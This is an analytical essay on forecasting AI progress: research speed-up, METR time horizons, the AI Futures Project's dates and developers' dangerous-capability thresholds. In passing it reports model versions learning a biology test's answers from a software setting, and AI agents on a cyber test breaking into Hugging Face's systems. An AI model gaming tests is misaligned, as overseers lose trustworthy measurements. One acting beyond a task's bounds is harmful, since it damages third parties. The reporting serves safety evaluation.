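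Informal polls at Anthropic gave figures of up to twelve. METR gave them little weight because staff had answered without much thought. Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From that report, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes each line of code was as good as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the reasoning.

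The formula may be too simple, because nobody has measured how much progress depends on labour and how much on compute. If labour matters more than Cotra assumes, a much smaller speed-up of researchers would explain the same benchmark trend.

### What a new slope does to a date

On dprkay's reading of the graph, Anthropic's index now rises about 29 points a year, which implies that it previously rose about 15 points a year. The table shows the wait for two hypothetical thresholds, one near and one far.

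| Pace of the index | 30 points away | 100 points away |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year (old slope) | 2.0 years | 6.7 years |
| 21 points a year (1.4 times, all developers) | 1.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 29 points a year (1.9 times, Anthropic) | 1.0 years | 3.4 years |
| 29 points a year, with the pace doubling every year | 0.8 years | 1.8 years |

Once the slope has risen, the choice of row hardly matters for a near threshold, but the last row halves the wait again for a distant one. People argue about this last case, in which the pace keeps rising because better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation of this kind implies superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

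A break in the trend also leaves a forecaster with less usable data, because including the data from before the break gives the wrong slope. The few data points since the break give only a rough estimate of the new slope. Under Farmer and Lafond's error formula, the typical error of a forecast three years ahead is about 60% larger when it is based on one yearly change than on five. Past cost curves also can't show whether the pace will keep doubling, because AI may help design its successors, and solar panels did not.

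### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project maintains the most detailed current model based on Cotra's method. The group also published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Its model, like Cotra's, turns growth in effective compute into a date, but it bases the requirement on what AI can already do at work, not on biology. One of the main milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

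In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set the threshold in three ways: from the length of tasks AI can complete, from AI companies' revenue, and from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The group prefers uplift and illustrates that method with three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put current uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and set the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

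Changing one number at a time shows where the uncertainty lies:

| Change | Date for the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's numbers | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Uplift today of 1.2 instead of 2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today of 1.04 instead of 2 | Spring 2030 |

The threshold was the largest unknown in the biological anchors report and is now one of the smallest. Uncertainty about the present value matters more, a problem that solar panel forecasts don't have because a panel's current price is known. A METR study estimated the current uplift from AI at a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic employees gave an average of 4.

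The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. But less than three months later, METR's report was unexpected under all three. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7 times. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

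The forecasters moved their dates earlier accordingly. Kokotajlo had already moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would replace all its human researchers with AI, would arrive before 2029. By 10 November all the forecasters expected it in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

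They checked the new date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Their model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 times speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
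| Extending staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid 2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on data from the same company, some of it from employees rating themselves. An error in that data, or a temporary burst of progress, would move several of the dates together. The date in the model's first row also moved later when the forecasters required the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May as well as 1.7 times in November.

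If a forecast moves by a year or more within three months, its error bars were too narrow. The forecasts also moved in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress was at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. Their group later raised that figure to between 70% and 90%, and now estimates that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario.

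Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) presents a model that has eight parameters and leaves out task length. The AI Futures model has 33 parameters, and one of them, which sets whether the growth in task length speeds up, could by itself move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

In Kwa's model, the tasks that AI cannot yet do limit the speed of research. If AI does a share f of the work almost instantly, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is twice as fast at 50%, ten times at 90%, and a hundred times at 99%. The median date for AI doing 99% of the work is 2032. Kwa chose cautious assumptions and wrote the model nine months before METR's assessment, so the model would probably give an earlier date today.

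Kwa also points out that nobody can properly test such a model against past data, because AI did very little AI research before 2025. These models make detailed predictions about a process with barely two years of history, and many of their inputs are judgment calls.

### Those who expect adoption to set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that forecasts of these dates focus on the wrong thing. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of products that use those methods and from the spread of those products through the economy. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers.

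The need for real-world testing may also slow the technology itself. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss self-driving cars and travel-booking agents, which have to fail in real conditions before engineers can fix them. Collecting the failures takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Waymo's record fits this explanation well, since its cars were safer than human drivers by 2023, but three years later it has about 4,500 of them.

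This argument may apply least to AI research. Experiments run on computers, results arrive in hours or days, and the company that builds the tool is also its first user, with no regulator to satisfy and no passengers to reassure. If AI can speed up its own development, its slow spread through hospitals and law firms would not prevent that. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

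But METR's figures cover tasks with clear answers, and choosing which experiments to run is a more open-ended task. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. In November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani restated the case, with more emphasis on that gap. They take automated AI research seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think AI is improving faster on work that a computer can check than on open-ended work, and that people and organisations will decide how fast the effects arrive.

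The two camps are partly forecasting different events. A Superhuman AI Researcher could exist inside one company in 2027 while most offices worked much as they do now. Revenue measures something between the existence of a capability and its effect on how people work. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, far faster than slow adoption would suggest, but it started from very little, and customers can pay for an AI model long before they reorganise any work around it.

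## Forecasting AI from the length of tasks it completes

AI models often master a benchmark within a couple of years, after which forecasters can no longer extend the trend in its scores. METR, the evaluator that studied Anthropic's research speed, uses a scale that should last longer. It measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and reports an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent can complete at a stated success rate.

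### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. They hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. They had no human times for 21 tasks, so they estimated them.

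Each AI agent then tried every task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally they fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes.

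A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR timed were new to each project. On tasks from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. An eight-hour horizon may therefore correspond to between half an hour and an hour and a half of work for somebody who knows the project.

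### How fast the horizon has grown

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes in April 2025. Over that period the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

In early 2026 METR replaced some tasks, added others for a total of 228, and measured 14 of the models again. The doubling time depends on the period and on the test set:

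| Period | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure is the same in both columns partly because METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023. For later models, the new tasks lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made progress between them look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

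Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the latest estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*: the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold a year, compared with just over threefold at the old rate.

Equal steps on this scale may not be equal steps in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) estimated from the data how hard tasks of each length are for AI, and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models moved through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, which probably inflated the growth rate for those years but can't explain the fast growth since then.

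### Forecasts made from the trend

METR's measurements allow a rough score for four forecasts:

| Forecast | Horizon forecast | Horizon measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-month trend, extended from o3 | 5 hours in February 2026 | 14.5 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | About 3 times too low |
| Fast progress that Greenblatt thought possible | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2.3 hours (GPT-5) | 3.5 times too high |
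| Faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, at 80% success | 4 hours at the end of 2025 | About 1 hour in February 2026 | 4 times too high |
| Ajeya Cotra, in January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | About 100 hours if the recent pace holds | About 4 times too low |

The third forecast drew criticism early. When GPT-5 came out, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gave the model's 80% horizon as 25 minutes, and a reader replied that this was strong evidence against the *AI 2027* curve.

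Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour horizon by December was close to an extension of the old trend. The best model METR had measured by January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 5.3 hours, so the forecast required 2.2 doublings, or one every six months. In February, Opus 4.6 achieved about two thirds of those doublings at once, and by March Cotra thought the forecast far too low.

METR cannot say exactly when the horizon passed 24 hours, because its test set had too few tasks hard enough to measure it. On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At a doubling every 3.6 months from February's 14.5 hours, the horizon would have passed 24 hours around the same time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted scores on Epoch AI's index into horizons and got 26.7 hours for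 the best model on 1 September, at the stricter standard of 80% success. Naam doubts that this figure describes real work, but it suggests that Cotra's number was almost certainly too low on METR's scale. The 100 hours in the table is extrapolated from a February figure that METR published shortly before correcting a mistake in its fitting.

These errors are large for forecasts of a year or less. But a fourfold error is only two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the recent pace. So a forecaster who misjudges the horizon by that much can still predict the date to within a year, if the threshold is known.

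### From half the time to 99 times in 100

METR uses a 50% success rate because it is the easiest to estimate, but few people would hand over work on those terms. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple rule for converting one success rate into another. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

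p = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon, h, is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The chances multiply, as they do in a task with many steps that all have to succeed.

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

t = h · ln(p)/ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh, and the 99% horizon is 1/69. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten.

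A factor of 69 is about 6.1 doublings, so the 99% horizon reaches any given length 6.1 doubling times after the 50% horizon does, or 43 months later at the seven-month pace and 22 months later at the 3.6-month pace. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes another 23 months at the slower pace or 12 at the faster one. If the model is right and the faster pace holds, agents will be able to do an eight-hour task 99 times in 100 about two years after they can do it half the time.

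Ord tested the rule on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, and it fitted fairly well. It has fitted later models worse:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured | 50% horizon divided by measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
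| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14.5 hours | 4.7 hours | 63 minutes | 14 |

The last row has wide error bars and predates METR's correction, but from the first row to the last, about a year, the 50% horizon doubled roughly every three months and the 80% horizon roughly every six months. Kwa and colleagues had found that the two grew at the same rate. If they no longer do, a forecast based on the 50% trend overestimates the length of tasks AI can complete reliably, by a growing margin.

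The 99% horizon depends heavily on which curve the forecaster fits. The table uses Ord's rule and METR's logistic curve at three degrees of steepness, each matched to a measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons:

| Curve | 99% horizon is shorter by a factor of | Lag at 7 months per doubling | Lag at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 69 | 43 months | 22 months |
| Logistic, 80% horizon 4 times shorter | 99 | 46 months | 24 months |
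| Logistic, 80% horizon 6 times shorter | 380 | 60 months | 31 months |
| Logistic, 80% horizon 14 times shorter | 6,000 | 88 months | 45 months |

For Opus 4.6, the first row gives a 99% horizon of about 13 minutes and the last gives nine seconds. Nobody has the data to choose between them. Kwa and colleagues would not give a confident figure even for a 95% horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result. If one task in fifty were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 98%. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to resemble the others, but the Opus 4.6 figures give some reason to doubt this.

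### How failures arise within a task

By 2026 several people had fitted curves in which the failure rate changes during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reviews this work. Hamilton found that the rate seemed to fall for leading models, and even faster for people. Ord then withdrew the half-life hypothesis, writing that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate", and concluded that the rate declines through a task.

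If that were true, an agent that got through the first hour of a long task would be less likely to fail in the second. But Zhao proves that METR's curve cannot show this, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent and half are easy. Its half-life is one hour on the hard ones and 100 hours on the easy ones, and its failure rate is constant within each task. Across the whole set, its 80% horizon is about 43 minutes and its 50% horizon is 4.9 hours, which is nearly seven times longer. Ord's rule predicts a factor of three. The successes on longer tasks come mostly from the easy half, so the agent appears to become more reliable the longer it works. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

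Zhao's result holds whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as it is for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. In these cases, the logistic curve fits equally well whether the failure rate within each task is constant or rising. Ord was therefore right to conclude in his retraction that the simple rule fails across a set of mixed tasks, but the curve does not show that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

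Repeated runs of the same task show whether an agent's successes are concentrated in particular tasks. If an agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, two runs of a task both succeed as often as one does. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard for it, both would succeed much less often. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao notes that Fithian found the same result on every run in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Zhao also describes another reanalysis, by Moss, that allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length and found that they move the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

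Much of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons therefore comes from the mix of hard and easy tasks. Forecasting the 99% horizon would require knowing that mix in the work people will assign.

Even repeated runs support a claim about what happens within a task only if the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this by giving small open models chains of arithmetic steps. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 when the task had 48 steps. Most of this drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains. These are small models on an artificial task, but the result gives a reason not to predict success on long tasks by multiplying the success rates of short ones.

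### Too few long tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Of the 228 tasks in the expanded set, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. The resulting 95% interval for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 2.8 to 12 hours, a range equal to more than seven months of progress at the recent pace. The interval was even wider on the old test set.

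The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons after allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. The one untested risk is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bend the trend.

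An error of a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which would move a forecast date by four months at the recent pace. Uncertainty about the curve's level is therefore a modest problem for forecasting dates, provided the estimated doubling rate is right and the tasks resemble the work that matters.

### Work that no program can mark

METR's original tasks all have answers that a program can check. Developers train models most intensively on such tasks because they can automatically reward correct answers millions of times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this kind of training works best.

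The November update therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks resemble the part of research where people decide what is worth doing, and feedback on those decisions can take months.

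In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, although the trend was about as steep on both. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Naam makes the strongest claim for a gap. He compares the 26.7 hours converted from the Epoch index with the horizons that OpenAI and Google have reported from inside their companies. At 80% success, the converted figure is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios fall to 33 and 41 when he compares the same models on both sides.

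Some of this gap may arise because real assignments include some that are impossible or badly described, while METR removes such tasks from its set. If one assignment in five were impossible, an agent would have to complete all the others to reach 80%. The converted horizons are also estimates far above the range that METR could measure reliably. Even so, a factor of 33 is five doublings, or a year and a half at the recent pace, and impossible tasks seem unlikely to explain all of it.

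Company data could eventually replace the test set as the basis for extrapolation, but the result would still depend on the curve assumed to relate success rate to task length. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Under Ord's rule, their half-life doubled in 7.6 months, which fits the old pace. Under METR's curve, with an 80% horizon four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, the 50% horizon doubled every 3.6 to 4.6 months, which fits the new one.

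### When AI could do a month of work

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a horizon of one working month, 167 hours, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The table does the same from the Opus 4.6 measurements of February 2026, for different success rates and both speeds:

| Standard for a 167-hour task | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | Early 2027 | Early 2028 |
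| 80% success | Spring 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 99% success, half-life rule | Early 2029 | Autumn 2031 |
| 99% success, METR's curve | Late 2030 | Mid 2035 |

The choice of success rate changes the forecast date more than the choice of pace. At the recent pace, requiring 99% success instead of 50% delays the date by about two to four years, while using the old pace for the 50% horizon delays it by one year.

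Of the four conditions for forecasting a date well, the time horizon comes closest to meeting the one about the record. It has nearly eight years of data, and its doubling time changes little when the estimates of how long the tasks take humans are changed. But the horizon's growth rate has roughly doubled over that period, so a forecaster has to decide how much of the older data still applies.

The horizon measures the quantity that decides only some events. It is a good measure for software tasks that a program can check, but it leaves out the choice of what to work on, which matters to a company deciding whether to replace its researchers.

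The horizon and success rate an AI would need to do a particular job are mostly unknown, and the table shows how much they matter. Berliner's chess forecast avoided this problem because the champion was rated on the same scale as the machines.

It is also unclear whether the causes of this trend will last. Much of the recent gain comes from training on tasks that can be marked automatically, which requires compute and so depends on spending by a few companies. Even if they keep spending, they may find it hard to extend the method to work where success takes months to judge.

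## Predicting when AI reaches a dangerous capability

Nobody has settled how reliable AI must be to do a month of office work in place of a person. Developers have at least written thresholds for dangerous capabilities into their safety policies.

### What the policies define

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
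|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a human |
| Cyber attack | Removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks today | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a human, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
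| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it needs them during development, and it has promised to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

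Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without added protections. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, paired capability levels with required protections, and the company committed to pause if it could not have them ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is built around a safety roadmap and risk reports, with rules for outside review, and the old safety levels now appear in an appendix.

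OpenAI's thresholds describe effects in the world. "Meaningful help" is the difference between what people achieve with a model and what they would have achieved without it, and measuring that takes a controlled trial. For most releases, companies test something easier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on four tests for the High level in biology:

| Test | Score | Score if refusals count as correct | Threshold |
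|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 48% | 63% | 36% |

OpenAI set these thresholds from the scores of human experts. It counts refusals as correct because it trains its models to refuse some of these questions, so a low score may hide real ability. On the hands-on test, whether the model exceeds the threshold depends entirely on whether refusals count as correct. Three of the four scores were above their thresholds, so OpenAI treated the model as High "precautionarily" and noted that laboratory studies might eventually change its conclusion.

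The tests for Critical biology are even further from the effect. One measures how well a model predicts the way small changes to a human protein affect its function. OpenAI mostly chose the thresholds through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting them is difficult. Extending the last model's gain on three of these tests gives very different waits:

| What the model predicts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Threshold | Further releases needed at that pace |
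|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function of an altered protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Entry of viruses into cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 15 |
| Assembly of a virus used in gene therapy | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 | Never |

Two models are far too few to establish a trend, but the table shows how much a predicted date can depend on which proxy the forecaster extrapolates.

The test scores themselves can also mislead. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, some versions of the model learned from the name of a setting in the test software how many answers were correct. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public test of cyber skills, but it may have remembered some of the security flaws from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws disclosed afterwards.

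For Critical cyber ability, OpenAI came closer to testing the effect itself. It had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system while experts supervised for safety but gave no advice. The model broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours. It took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that lacked some protections, and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release.

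Irregular, an outside security company, also tested Astra on 226 challenges. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for the previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target. The threshold requires success against "many hardened" systems. OpenAI had to judge whether two were enough, and it decided that Astra had met the threshold.

### Thresholds reached so far

Developers have often treated a threshold as crossed because they could not show that it had not been:

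| Threshold | Date | Company's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, help with biological weapons | May 2025 | Could not rule it out for Claude Opus 4 |
| OpenAI, High biology | July 2025 | Treated as reached, as a precaution, for ChatGPT agent |
| OpenAI, High cyber | February 2026 | Treated as reached |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber | 7 August 2026 | Could not rule it out for GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber | 1 September 2026 | Reached by GPT-6 Astra |
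| OpenAI, High AI research | November 2026 | Reached by GPT-6.2 Astra |

The two dates for Critical cyber ability come from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). The November rating comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

It would be hard to score a forecast of any of these events. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology since July 2025, but more than a year later it still called this a precaution, so there is no confirmed date. The two dates for Critical cyber ability are only 25 days apart, but they mark different events, since the company was uncertain in August and had decided by September.

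Harm can also come before the declared threshold. In the summer of 2026, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, AI agents taking one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved. The break-in was a small-scale example of the harm the thresholds are supposed to warn of.

### The virology forecast

The clearest test of a forecast in this area comes from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), for which the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, then estimated it again assuming AI had gained certain abilities. One was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test in the first row of OpenAI's biology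 results.

Most participants expected AI to match the team only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, at least five years earlier. When researchers published the test that month, several models already outperformed most human experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The forum post *AI and biological risk* reports that the best AI outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities.

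The test was new, so forecasters had no past scores to extend. They also misjudged AI's abilities at the time as much as its future progress, since AI was probably close to the threshold when they answered. The kind of quantity they were forecasting doesn't explain this miss well, because a test score is measurable and the team's score was a fixed target.

Participants may also have been thinking of the ability itself, which is harder to acquire than a good score on 322 multiple-choice questions. If so, their dates for the ability could still be reasonable, but their risk estimates would be harder to use, because those estimates depend on the assumption that an AI with the score would have the ability.

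The median expert put the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained the listed abilities. Nobody will be able to check these estimates soon. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher one, so going a decade without one would be little evidence for either.

The Forecasting Research Institute later asked for forecasts of an outcome that it could score and that was closer to real harm. Active Site, a research group, was running a randomised trial to test whether access to AI helps novices do molecular biology in a laboratory. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes the institute's survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They predicted the trial's results and recorded in advance how different results would change their estimates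 of the risk. Such forecasts don't need a date, and a government can use them as soon as the trial ends.

Developers' short-range warnings have been more accurate than the experts' dates. In June 2025 OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High level in biology, and the next month it treated a model as High. This was a much easier forecast to make, because the company had already seen the unreleased models.

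OpenAI first treated a model as having reached its High threshold for cyber attack in February 2026, and six months later it could not rule out that a model had reached the Critical threshold. A company that had planned in February to have Critical-level protections ready within a year would have been about six months late.

### Why dangerous abilities could arrive early

The record of self-driving cars suggests that thresholds arrive later than people predict. One argument says that dangerous abilities should do the opposite. It has four premises:

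1. The reliability a system needs depends on what a failure costs the person using it.
2. A failure in a driverless car can kill someone, so the car has to succeed on nearly every trip.
3. Someone misusing AI can often fail cheaply and try again, and may need only one success.
4. AI reaches a low success rate on a task long before it reaches a high one.

If all four are true, AI becomes dangerous at a much lower success rate than it needs to be a good product, so it will become dangerous sooner.

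The arithmetic behind the third premise is simple. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

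If each try has a small probability p of success, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p tries. Kalra and Paddock's rule for testing cars has the same form, requiring about 3/f miles without a failure, where f is the failure rate per mile being tested. Testing cars for rare failures takes years of driving, but an attacker with a success rate of one in a thousand needs about 3,000 tries, which may cost very little if software makes them.

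The fourth premise follows from any curve in which success falls as tasks get longer. Under Ord's half-life rule, an agent succeeds 1% of the time on tasks 6.6 times as long as its 50% horizon. Under METR's logistic curve, if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, those tasks are 99 times as long as the 50% horizon. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as they have recently, AI would reach 1% success at a given task length 10 to 24 months before it reached 50%. It would reach 99% about two years after 50%, so the threshold for misuse (1%) could come roughly three or four years before the threshold for a product that people trust (99%). However, nobody has checked either curve at success rates as low as 1%.

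In Irregular's tests on ten long attack scenarios, Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average. A car that completed only 59% of its trips would be useless, but Astra's success rate was high enough for it to solve nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

### When repeating doesn't help

The formula assumes that each try is independent. Suppose an AI succeeds 20% of the time against half of all targets and never against the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, so the formula gives a near certainty of success after 100 tries. But an attacker who has picked one target has at most a 50% chance, however many times they try. The model before Astra solved six of Irregular's ten scenarios and had an average success rate of 27% over all ten, so it must have averaged about 45% on those six and 0% on the other four.

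This objection is weaker than it looks when an attacker doesn't care which target they hit, because they can move on to an easier one. It also weakens with each new model. Astra solved three more scenarios than its predecessor, so some tasks that looked impossible only required a newer model.

Failures can also be costly or bring the police. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p and gets the attacker caught or blocked with probability q. An attacker who keeps going until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

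p/(p + q)

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per try and no risk of being caught is almost certain to succeed eventually. If each try also carries a 5% risk of being caught, and being caught ends the attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is only 17%. Defenders can therefore make a weak AI much less dangerous by detecting failed attempts and acting on them, even if each try is no harder. OpenAI relies partly on this in biology, where it uses refusals, blocks and bans to create what it calls "meaningful friction".

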